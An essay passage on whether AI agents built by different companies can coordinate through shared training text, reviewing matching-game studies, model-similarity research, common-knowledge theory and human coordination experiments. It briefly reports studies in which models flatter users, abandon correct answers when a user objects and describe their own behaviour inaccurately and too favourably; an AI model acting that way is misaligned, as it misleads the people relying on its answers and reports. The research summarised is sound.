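When trying to match, pairs of different models chose alike more often than pairs of people, by 22 points, which is probably the best single result in favour of the inference. But the models were already 23 points ahead when picking without trying to match. Trying to match raised the rate by 16 points for the models and 17 for the people.

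The formula above also divides the models' failures to match into two parts. Copies of the same model failed to match 28% of the time because each model's answers vary between runs. Pairing different models raised the failure rate by another 19 points because the models favour different answers. If every model always gave its most likely answer, the first part would disappear, but the second could grow or shrink. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of a model matched more often at the lowest temperature, but they didn't report the same test for different models.

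The models changed their answers when they had to match a partner, rather than just giving their usual ones more often. Asked for any positive number, they answered "1" only 5.8% of the time, but this rose to 78.8% when they had to match. For cities, the most common answer changed from Tokyo to Paris. The models seem to have chosen with a partner in mind, as the Norwich students did.

Trying to anticipate a partner's answer sometimes made the models less likely to match. When they were simply picking an athlete, 67.6% of answers were LeBron James. When they were trying to match, 37.0% were LeBron James and 33.5% Lionel Messi, with Cristiano Ronaldo and Michael Jordan at about 13% each. Those shares imply that two randomly drawn answers would match about 48% of the time when the models were picking, but only 29% when they were trying to match. For letters of the alphabet, the models split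 between "e" (50.1%), the most common letter in English, and "a" (46.3%), the first letter. Either rule would have worked if every model had used it. People mostly wrote "a" and would have matched slightly more often than the models.

There are three reasons to be careful with the 53%:

- The instructions for matching told models to "think thoroughly" and the instructions for picking did not. Parikh found that 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers with reasoning switched on than off, even with nobody to match. Extra thinking may therefore explain part of the 16-point gain. It can't explain all of the models' behaviour, because the group told to avoid matching got the same advice and agreed much less.
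- Not all the "different" models came from different developers. Of the 120 possible pairs, 13 have both models from one company, and in 4 more, one model is DeepSeek's adaptation of a model from the other's family. If those 17 pairs matched as often as copies do, the remaining pairs would average about 50%, so this changes little.
- The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could do better or worse. Parikh found that later releases became more conformist in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen lines, while some of the newest Claude models moved away from the common answers.

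It also isn't clear how much the models reasoned about their partner. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that they were playing an identical copy and others that they were playing a person. The models' written reasoning differed a good deal, but copies of a model matched each other about as often in both cases. The models could have changed their answers, for instance from Toyota to Ford, the more popular car maker among the human subjects, and still matched as often.

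*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment posted online, avoided the problem of related models by using one from each of five companies: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 75 prompts once and was told that it would score a point for every other model that gave the same answer. The scores imply that about 43% of pairings matched. All five models gave "7" for a number between 1 and 10, and four chose Springfield as a minor American town. But when the prompt was "An AI model", Grok 4 answered "Grok". Many of the prompts were deliberately odd ("a surprising word", "the shortest joke"), and there was no picking group or human group, so the 43% isn't comparable with the 53%.

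### When models share everything

Two copies of one model share the same corpus and post-training, so their results show how well models can coordinate when their training overlaps completely. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models against copies of themselves in one-round games without messages. They told each model that its partner was the same model, and they rotated the option labels so that a habit of choosing the first one couldn't be mistaken for coordination.

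On their scale, 0 is the result of the game's worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of them. Most of the eleven smaller open models got only part of the possible gain. When these open models played in two teams of two or three agents with three actions each, nearly all their scores fell below 0. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two stronger models out of the team games because of the cost. Similarly, the weakest model in Ballestero and colleagues' test matched its own copies only 39% of the time.

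Complete overlap is therefore no guarantee of a match, at least for weaker models. A partly shared corpus can hardly be one.

Mixed groups did much worse in a different game, the stag hunt. Everyone does best by hunting the stag together, but a hunter who tries it without enough help loses out, while hunting hare is safe. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents from four model families never cooperated when they couldn't send messages, compared with 52.2% cooperation in a "coalition" setting that drew on models from the same family. This fits the idea that models from the same family coordinate better, but the stag hunt tests trust as well as shared focal points. Also, 0% cooperation isn't the same as 0% coordination, because agents who all hunt hare have still made compatible choices, though the outcome is poor.

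### Similar answers without a partner

Most research on how alike the models are does not test coordination. Readers may be tempted to use it as evidence for the inference because it covers far more models and questions than the matching tests do.

Jiang and colleagues collected 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and had each model answer every request 50 times. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared the embeddings. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of the same iPhone case shared some identical phrases.

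In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that those numbers need a better comparison, because two answers to the same prompt are bound to resemble each other in topic and format. They looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found that 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, one of the levels Jiang and colleagues had used to show convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some real convergence remained. Neither group collected human answers, so how people would score is unknown.

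The two groups also disagree about the paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In a new sample of 750 answers from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5% and the weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer images. One dominant answer makes coordination easier than two clusters would. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so agents would probably find it harder to coordinate on other topics.

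Similarity of meaning is a weak guide to whether two agents' choices match. One agent might save its files in a folder called "client-invoices" while another looks in "invoices_clients". An embedding model would place those names close together, but the second agent still would not find the files.

Questions with exact answers avoid that problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. They counted only the questions both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues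 controlled for the models' size and the company that made them.

It is hard to predict focal points from these numbers. Exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and students who had never met would also fall for the same ones. A few answer keys may be mistaken, so two models that both answered correctly would be counted as making the same error. And the goal in an exam is to find the true answer, whereas each calendar agent needs to give the same answer as the other.

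Parikh's census records exact answers, which can be roughly compared with those from studies in which American students listed members of a category. On 20 shared categories, the top answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students' first responses. Only 31% of students named "oak" as their first tree. Countries were the one clear exception. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, but the models gave that answer only twice in 820 replies, and their other answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and other countries. Living in the United States gave the students an obvious answer that the models, which had no location, lacked.

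Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of models that agreed more when picking without a partner also tended to agree more when trying to match. But a strong habit can break down once models start to think about each other, as with the athletes, and models can also settle on an answer their habits would never have suggested, as with the number 1. Measuring how often two agents will match therefore requires giving them a reason to match and counting their matches.

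### Pretraining or something later

Suppose two companies' models do choose alike. Line 3 of the argument credits their pretraining, but there are other candidates.

Parikh could examine this directly because some open projects publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. After pretraining, 23% of OLMo 3.1 32B's replies matched the most popular answers among the 105 models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses, raised the share to 54%. After two later stages, which train on preferences and rewards, it was 57%. On that measure, most of the agreement appears to come from post-training.

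But a model fresh from pretraining hasn't learned to answer questions properly, so part of the jump comes from learning to reply. Parikh avoided this problem by measuring the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to a shortlist of about six popular answers per category. The 105 models' favourite already ranked first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share was 68% both before and after fine-tuning. So the preference for "oak" over "elm" seems to exist by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning gets the model to act on it. This is good evidence for line 3, although it comes from a few open models, and the leading companies' models may differ.

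The pretrained OLMo 3.1 32B never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts at picking a word. After fine-tuning, it was the top answer, at 14%, and later training stages reduced its share to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but in the examples that teach the model to use tools, a fictional random-word tool returns it more often than any other word. Parikh treats this as a correlation and hasn't shown that those examples caused the habit. If they did, other developers' models could have picked up the same habit from similar fine-tuning data, without a common corpus.

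Post-training can also make related models choose differently. DeepSeek built its v3-0324 and v3.2 models on the same pretrained base, but their favourite answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories.

Training on another model's outputs also makes models more alike, and it can do so even when different companies built them. Three of the models in Ballestero and colleagues' test are versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own R1 model, so if one of them matches R1, that training may be the reason. Jiang and colleagues suggest that machine-written text in the training data may explain some of the resemblance they found. Such text could get into pretraining too, because recent web pages include a lot of chatbot writing. In that case, even Parikh's pretrained models may have learned some of their preferences from other models.

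Some models from different companies may not have been built separately. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture also agreed on more errors than unrelated models did.

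None of these studies changed the corpus while keeping everything else fixed. Researchers could do this on a small scale by pretraining models on two sets of web pages with no documents in common, giving them identical post-training, and comparing their match probability with that of models pretrained on the same set. But two halves of the English-language web would both mention oaks and roses often, so the models might match just as well. That would be evidence against the importance of shared documents, but not against the importance of shared culture. Testing for culture would require corpora written by people who live differently.

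## Knowing what the other party knows

Two agents can learn the same convention from their training text and still fail to coordinate, because neither knows that the other has learned it. Suppose both users' calendars show a weekly meeting in town, and both agents follow the rule that a meeting goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. Nobody has cancelled this week. If the first agent doesn't know that the second follows the rule, it may keep its user from going in case the other user doesn't come. Agents can also wrongly assume that a partner shares their convention, like the Hanabi players that relied on the Good Touch Principle when their partners weren't using it.

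Finding out that the second agent follows the rule may not be enough. If the second agent doesn't know that the first one follows it too, it may expect the first user to stay away and keep its own user at home. In that case the first agent should keep its user at home as well. The knowledge builds up in levels:

1. Both agents follow the rule.
2. Each knows that the other follows it.
3. Each knows that the other knows this.
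4. Each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

A doubt at one level can undo everything below it. Common knowledge of the rule leaves no level at which a doubt could start.

### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) showed that two players can know a fact to any finite number of levels and still behave quite differently from players who have common knowledge of it.

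In a simplified version of the game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, Lizzi and Joanna each choose between acting and doing nothing. A player who does nothing gets 0. A player who acts gets 2 if conditions are good and the other player acts too, and loses 4 otherwise. She should therefore act only if the probability $p$ she assigns to getting 2 is at least 2/3, since below that her expected payoff, $2p - 4(1-p)$, is negative.

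Conditions are good with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi can see whether they are. If they are, her computer automatically emails Joanna's, and the two computers automatically confirm each message they receive until one gets lost. Each message has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of getting lost, say 1%. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

- If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, conditions are bad, so she does nothing.
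- If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either conditions are bad (probability 0.51) or they are good and Lizzi's message got lost (0.49 × 0.01). The chance that they are good is below 1%, so Joanna does nothing.
- If Lizzi's computer has sent one message, no reply has come. Either her message got lost, with probability $\varepsilon$, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. The chance that Joanna received it is therefore $(1-\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$, or 49.7%. If she didn't, she will do nothing. Lizzi can't be two-thirds sure that Joanna will act, so she does nothing either.
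- If Joanna's computer has sent one message, she is in the same position with respect to her reply.

The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. After ten messages each, Lizzi knows that conditions are good, knows that Joanna knows, and so on for many more levels, yet neither of them acts. If they had both heard this over a loudspeaker at the same time, they could have acted and collected 2 each.

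Rubinstein called the example paradoxical, and it is hard to imagine two real people holding back after ten confirmations. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) makes the wider objection that ordinary human coordination never reaches the ideal state, and that people with imperfect knowledge and limited understanding rely on heuristics instead.

Game theory can accommodate much of this. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that players often don't need certainty, as long as they are confident enough at every level. Lizzi and Joanna don't meet this weaker condition, because a player who is waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely that her own message got lost than that the reply did. An announcement over a faulty loudspeaker could meet it. If each player hears the announcement 95% of the time, a player who hears it is 95% sure that the other did too, and she needs to be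 only 67% sure to act.

### How much confidence is enough

The weekly meeting has the structure of a stag hunt. For example, each user might get 4 if both attend, 0 if she attends alone, and 3 if she spends the afternoon at her desk, whatever the other does.

| | Second user goes | Second user stays |
|---|---|---|
| **First user goes** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First user stays** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the second user goes with probability $p$, going is worth $4p$ to the first user. Her agent should send her only if $4p \geq 3$, so it needs to be at least 75% confident that the second user will go.

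Suppose the agent is 90% sure that its partner has the convention, and 80% sure that a partner who has it will act on it. It expects a partner without the convention to stay away. It therefore puts the chance that its partner will go at 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Going is then worth 0.72 × 4 = 2.88, which is less than the 3 from staying, so the agent keeps its user at her desk. If the second agent makes the same estimates, it does the same. Both users then get 3 instead of 4, even though both agents have the convention and each is fairly sure that the other does.

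The estimate of 80% is also too high, because a partner that does this calculation won't act on the convention. But if a little more information had made both agents 95% sure that the other had the convention, their confidence would have been 76%, and both would have sent their users.

The confidence an agent needs depends on the payoffs. When two agents must pick the same one of ten slots, neither has a safe alternative, so each should pick the slot the other is most likely to pick, even if it expects a match only one time in five. Good results in matching games therefore don't show that agents would, or should, risk relying on each other. The 53% match rate between different models in Ballestero and colleagues' test, for instance, would fall well short of what the meeting requires.

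### Where people get their confidence

*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* describes an experiment with almost the same structure as the meeting. People chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working together for a higher one, which they would receive only if their partner made the same choice. More of them chose to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger told both, or when each found out privately. The messenger gave both partners the same facts as the loudspeaker, but less assurance about what the other knew.

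Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, argued that much of culture works like the loudspeaker. Each person wants to take part only if others will, so a group needs occasions where everyone can see that everyone else has received the message. He used this to explain why the organisers of French Revolutionary festivals liked circular forms, in which people can see one another, and why beer and internet companies buy so much advertising during the Super Bowl. Viewers learn about the product and also learn that millions of other people have just learned about it. Wedding guests likewise learn of the marriage and see that the other guests have too. As Chwe says in *From weddings to football the value of communal activities*, "You'd never have a wedding by just sending a fax to everybody."

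Strangers who haven't witnessed the same public events can look for signs of group membership, such as an accent, a uniform or a familiar phrase. These signs often emerge in the first minute of conversation. In 1987 the psychologists Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark asked pairs of people, some of whom knew New York, to arrange pictures of its landmarks by talking about them. Partners worked out each other's expertise almost immediately, since naming a building shows knowledge of the city and describing its roof instead suggests a lack of it. They then adjusted their own use of names and descriptions to suit.

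Closeness can also make people too confident. *The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which one student directed another to move objects around a grid. The student moving the objects could see five slots that were hidden from the director. In some trials, one of those slots held an object that also fit the director's instruction, such as a toy mouse when the director said "the mouse" and meant a computer mouse. Students grabbed the hidden object in 24% of these trials when the director was a friend and 15% when the director was a stranger. They were about equally likely to glance at it first (63% and 65%), but were slower to correct themselves with a friend.

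Savitsky and colleagues also asked 24 married couples to convey meanings with ambiguous phrases, such as "What have you been up to?", which could express suspicion or friendly interest. Listeners chose among four meanings. Speakers expected their spouses to understand them better than strangers would, but spouses did not do measurably better. With only 12 sessions, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, and in a similar study of student couples, partners did slightly better than strangers. In both studies, speakers overestimated how well they had communicated, and they did so more with their partners than with strangers.

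Closeness helps when two people's perspectives actually overlap. Savitsky and colleagues give the example of a chef and a sous-chef, who deal with a narrow range of things and can say a lot with a raised eyebrow. People run into trouble when they assume that the overlap extends to other matters.

Overconfidence does less harm in the weekly meeting than in these experiments. If both agents are too sure that the other will come, both users go and each gets 4. But confidence doesn't help when the message is vague. If the invitation says "the usual café" and the users have different cafés in mind, even very confident agents will send them to different places.

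### What a model can tell about its partner

A training corpus is more like a message delivered to each person separately than an announcement over a loudspeaker. Each model learns from its own copy of the text, and most pages contain no sign of which other models will learn from them. Famous sources are a partial exception. If a model has learned how often developers train on Wikipedia, and knows that its partner is a language model, it has some grounds for expecting its partner to know what Wikipedia says.

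We know little about whether models work this out unprompted, since most experiments tell them. Researchers have tested more directly whether a model can recognise which model wrote a text. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed models from five families one another's answers, including mathematical solutions, summaries and opinions on moral questions, and asked them to pick which family had written each one from a list. The models were best at recognising their own family's answers, and many recognised more than 90% of them.

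That figure is easy to inflate, because a model that always named its own family would score 100%. On F1, a measure that also penalises false claims, the GPT models scored only 0.37 out of 1 for recognising their own family's mathematics. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), some models claimed a large share of the texts as their own, regardless of who had written them. When models had to identify which of ten models had written a text, their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

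Choi and colleagues also found that models recognized the author model 33.8% of the time when it had been released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% of the time when it had been released later. This limits mutual knowledge from pretraining. Two models can't both have learned about each other that way, however much text they share, because developers stop collecting a model's training text before they release the model. If model A has read about model B, then B was released before A's text ended, and B's own text ended even earlier, before A was released. The older model may know about the newer one's predecessors, and it can look up the newer one if it has access to web search.

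A model might not need to know which model it is dealing with if most models behave alike. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes simple programs written to reproduce the choices of different players in a strategic game. After their numerical settings were refitted, the programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 could describe each other's models almost as well as their own. The program for GPT OSS 120B could not, and the program for human players predicted the models poorly. In that game, any of the first three models would often have been right to expect its partner to play as it did, but not if the partner was GPT OSS or a person.

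### Telling a model who its partner is

In Ballestero and colleagues' matching game, copies of a model matched only 1.7 percentage points more often when told that they faced a copy than when told just that they faced another language model. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. If models use what they know about a partner, telling them more should change what they do. When told they faced a copy, the copies did write much more about looking for a uniquely obvious answer, and less about what the other might find obvious.

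Beliefs about a partner can matter more in some other games. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) used one in which everybody guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all players reason it through, they should guess 0, but less thorough players push the average up. Some prompts described the other players as humans, and others described them as AI models. As the title indicates, the models treated themselves as more rational than people. Guesses based on that belief are some evidence of how models see their partners, but the game has only one equilibrium, so it doesn't test whether players can settle on one of several.

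In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested cooperation by having two models from different companies play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, both models received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A model got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, so it scored highest in a single round by keeping everything, although both models did better if both contributed than if neither did. The experimenters told each model that its partner was "another AI agent" in half the games, and falsely told it that it was playing itself in the other half.

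The table shows how much being told this changed the average contribution, in points out of 10. In the first study, the prompts repeated the rules and the partner's name every round and asked for reasoning. The second study reworded the prompts and dropped the reminders and the request for reasoning.

| Model | Both told to serve the group: first study | Second study | Both told to be selfish: first study | Second study |
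|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first study, models told to be selfish became more generous when they thought they were playing themselves, and models told to serve the group became less generous. Most of this disappeared in the second study, and some differences reversed. The repeated reminders may have caused part of the effect. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on them and once counted a "SEVENTH reminder".

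In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) used a stag hunt closer to the weekly meeting, in which the safe choice also paid 3 and hunting the stag alone paid 0. They gave models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to theirs, and told them that the other agent could see the score too. This shared visibility makes the score work like a public announcement.

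The five models in this part of the study already hunted the stag often with no score. High scores changed this little, but low scores made the models hunt it less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted the stag less often at scores below 80% than with no score, though never less than half the time. Evidence of a shared background may therefore have little effect on models that already tend to cooperate, while evidence of a different background can make them cooperate less.

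Less reassuringly, the models paid little attention to where a score came from. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, Kundu and colleagues sometimes told the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised it as noise, but even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%.

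The models also overestimated their similarity to others, much as Savitsky's speakers overestimated how well their partners understood them. The clearest case involved Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The models' answers often disagreed, but when a model read another's answers and reasoning, it usually rated the two of them as very similar. In the prisoner's dilemma games that followed, mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points and mutual defection gave each 1. Because both players overestimated their similarity, they averaged 1.62 points using their own ratings, compared with 1.02 when the researchers supplied scores based on actual agreement.

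Knowing a partner's name can also help with practical work. Choi and colleagues had one model explain a mathematics problem in writing to help another model solve it. When the writer knew which model it was writing for, accuracy rose by up to 10% for weaker solvers and barely changed for the strongest. The writers often gave weak solvers more structured explanations, such as bullet points. The benefit came from knowing what the partner found difficult, which is different from sharing a background with it.

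Information about identity can harm cooperation in larger groups. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied groups of 9 to 25 agents from three to five families of open models. Each agent chose two others to message in every round, so agents could favour their own family. Cooperation got worse when the prompts gave the agents an identity. People have the same problem with uniforms and accents, which show who belongs to a group and who doesn't.

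### Have models read enough about models?

A defender of the argument from culture could reply that models don't need to be told what they have in common. Their training text contains a great deal about language models, including what developers train them on and how they tend to answer. A model that knows its partner is also a language model could infer that both were trained on much of the same text, and that the partner can infer this too. The levels of common knowledge would then follow from one shared fact, much as they do for two people who discover they grew up in the same town.

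Some evidence supports this. In Aharon and colleagues' games, some models chose the first option because they expected another language model to do so. Two models that share such a theory can coordinate if both act on it, even if the theory is false.

The weekly meeting is harder because an agent has to judge whether this particular partner is more than 75% likely to go, and models aren't very good at this sort of prediction. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They then measured the correlation between the predictions and what the models did, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

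The models' predictions about themselves scored 0.04 with only a description of the situation and 0.24 with the exact test questions. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" scored slightly higher, at 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar concluded that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little special knowledge of themselves.

That is what the defender of the argument needs, but the theory is weak. The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted a given model's behaviour much better, with a correlation of 0.53, so the models were more alike than their predictions showed. These tests covered bias, flattery, misuse and similar behaviour. Models might be better at predicting how others will act on a familiar convention, but that would need a separate test.

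An agent could ask its partner which action it plans to take. This is more useful than asking "Do you usually keep to this rule?", because Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models describe themselves inaccurately and too favorably. In the stag hunts of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, agents could send each other a single word. Some tried "together" or "cooperate", but "stag", the name of the cooperative action, worked best. It appeared in 73% of messages in the rounds where they cooperated.

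## Rival conventions within one culture and one corpus

If an agent proposes a meeting on 03/04/2026, some readers will take the date as 3 April and others as March 4. People in Britain and India usually write the day first, and people in the United States write the month first. A large corpus contains many dates of both kinds, so a language model can learn both conventions without belonging to either group, but it can't tell from that knowledge alone which one the sender was using.

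Suppose two agents receive this date and each independently reads it day-first with probability 0.8. Both choose April 3 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and March 4 with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, one user turns up a month before the other. The sender has to be there too, and if she is American and means March 4, both agents read the date correctly only 4% of the time.

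The 68% figure depends on the agents reading the date independently. If they relied on the same clues, and so read the same 80% of messages day-first, they would always agree. Clues can make agreement much more likely even when the agents use them imperfectly. For example, if the message mentions a price in pounds and each agent then reads the date day-first with probability 0.98, they agree about 96% of the time.

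A numeric date could be in day-first or month-first order if the day is 12 or lower, and the two readings differ unless the day and the month are the same number. This makes 132 dates a year ambiguous, more than a third of the calendar. A date like 13/04/2026 has only one possible reading, so an agent that finds one elsewhere in the same conversation can use it to interpret the others.

### How people know which convention applies

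A Londoner who gets a letter from her dentist reads the date as day first without weighing up probabilities. She has written dates that way since school and assumes that a dentist in the same city does too. If she switched to the American order, she would miss appointments and her colleagues would complain about the dates in her emails, so she would soon switch back. She knows what other people expect because she belongs to the group, and the penalties keep her habits in line with those expectations.

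*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) describes ethical norms as tending to be alike within groups and different between them. Its simplest model of this pattern is a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

Basu and Weibull (2002) applied the idea to punctuality, which many people regard as part of a nation's character. Arriving on time makes sense if everyone expects meetings to start on time, but if everyone expects the others to be late, a punctual person waits alone. The same society can settle into either pattern, so someone who is always on time may only be responding to what she expects of others, and might stop if she moved somewhere people usually arrive late.

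A pretrained model has learned from descriptions of both kinds of society but takes part in neither. Without information about the situation, it follows whichever convention its training made more likely, which may be wrong for the sender.

Accents and other signs of group membership can help when the options are equally good, as they are with dates. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* simulated agents that learned from rewards and could see each other's group markers. When one option brought a larger reward than the other, the agents generally all settled on it and the markers made no difference.

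For an agent, the markers might be an address, a currency or the spelling of "colour". These can conflict. An American company's London office may write in British English, bill in dollars and use software that puts the month first in dates.

Penalties can also keep groups apart. *Coordination and culture* presents an evolutionary model in which a culture makes some behaviour taboo. Two groups can then permanently fail to coordinate, even though coordination is possible and would leave nobody worse off. But strict taboos sometimes make coordination easier. Outsiders who know that a group's members won't change their behaviour have to adopt the group's norms to coordinate with it.

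### What a written standard can settle

ISO 8601, an international standard for writing dates and times, puts the year first, then the month, then the day, so 3 April 2026 becomes 2026-04-03. Readers don't need to know where the writer comes from or belong to any group themselves. Hardly anybody writes the year, then the day, then the month, so readers can also tell from the format which convention the writer is following, which removes much of the doubt about whether a partner knows and uses the same rule.

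Calendar programs already exchange dates in a similar form. Misreadings are more likely when an agent has to interpret what a person has typed, and the standard can't help with that. An agent that converts "03/04" into 2026-03-04 has guessed that the month comes first. If it guessed wrong, the next agent receives a date that looks clear and has no reason to question it.

A standard also can't resolve details that its users leave out. ISO 8601 allows a writer to omit the time zone, so "2026-04-03T10:00" means 10:00 local time. Agents in London and New York could both read the date as 3 April and still schedule their users to join the same call five hours apart.

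If two agents coordinate by using the ISO 8601 date format, shared pretraining is part of the reason, because both models probably learned the format from their training text. The other reasons are that people wrote the standard and developers chose to use it.

### Indian and American players

People with different expectations can fail to coordinate even when they all understand the rules. In *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, Jackson and Xing (2014) ran online experiments with more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. Two players each chose one of three ways to divide some money, and they got paid only if they chose the same one.

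| Division | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Favours the first player | 50 cents | 20 cents |
| Favours the second player | 20 cents | 50 cents |

Most people chose the equal division, but players in India chose an unequal one more often than Americans did, sometimes even when it left them with the smaller share. In *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a research institute's account of the study, Jackson explains that a player may settle for 20 cents if she expects the other person to choose an unequal split, because otherwise she gets nothing.

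Suppose a player thinks her partner will choose the equal division with probability $q$, and otherwise the division that gives the partner 50 cents and her 20. Choosing the equal division earns her $30q$ cents on average and giving way earns her $20(1-q)$, so giving way is better if $q$ is below 0.4. A player who puts $q$ at 0.8 should insist on equality, and one who puts it at 0.3 should give way. They may care equally about fairness and reason equally well, but they expect different things of their partners.

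When both players came from the same population, they predicted each other's choices more accurately, coordinated more often and earned more. Indian players wrongly expected Americans to choose unequal divisions as often as Indians did, and Americans expected Indians to play like Americans. According to Jackson, the players weren't necessarily aware of the differences and projected their own culture onto the other group.

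The difference between the countries may not be entirely cultural. Twenty cents buys more in India, which could make players there more willing to settle for it. Whatever the cause, each group's expectations worked at home but failed with the other group.

### Merging two private codes

People can develop rival conventions within minutes, even when they attend the same university and speak the same language. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) had pairs of American students develop private codes, then merged the pairs to simulate a company merger.

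Both students in a pair had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, one student, the manager, saw which eight pictures to pick and in what order, and had to describe them to the other, the employee, who tried to pick them out. Both earned $1 minus a deduction that grew with the time they took. They swapped roles every round for 20 rounds.

One pair began with a long description of a picture, covering three people, their clothes, their hair and some charts on two computers. After several rounds, they just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". Any of these names would have worked, but a student from another pair would have had trouble recognising the picture from the name.

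In each of the 11 sessions, the experimenters then merged two pairs. One student became the permanent manager, with her old partner and a student from the other pair as her employees. She described the pictures to both employees at once for another ten rounds.

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| First round | 249 seconds |
| Last round before the merger | 48 seconds |
| First round after the merger | 130 seconds |
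| Rounds 1 to 5 after the merger | 111 seconds |
| Rounds 6 to 10 after the merger | 61 seconds |

In all 11 sessions, times were slower in the five rounds after the merger than in the five before it. Five control groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the pairs, so the extra employee probably didn't cause the slowdown. The merger also slowed the manager's old partner, who took 114 seconds in the first round after it. She already knew the code but had to listen while the manager explained the pictures to somebody else.

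The merged groups never fully got back to their old speed, although their 130 seconds was much better than the 249 that beginners needed. They had learned something useful about the pictures and the task, but not enough to make up for the lack of a common code.

Before the merger, the students predicted how fast the new group would be. They had just spent 20 rounds building a code and could see all of both pairs' times. They predicted 69 seconds on average, but the groups averaged 86 over the ten rounds. Of 43 predictions, 33 were too optimistic. Only the student left out of each merged group would earn a bonus for a good prediction, but nobody knew yet who that would be, so they all had a reason to predict carefully.

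Managers and the employees who joined them from another pair also tended to blame each other. In one session, the manager's old pair had called a picture "coffee mugs" and the new employee's pair had called it "cupboard in back", and the two spent nearly a minute on it. When the employee asked whether the picture had a cupboard, the annoyed manager told her to look for the mugs. On a nine-point scale of competence, new employees gave the manager 4.8 on average and their old partner 6.7. Managers and their old partners recognised that the newcomer had a harder job, but still tended to rate the newcomer as less competent than they rated each other.

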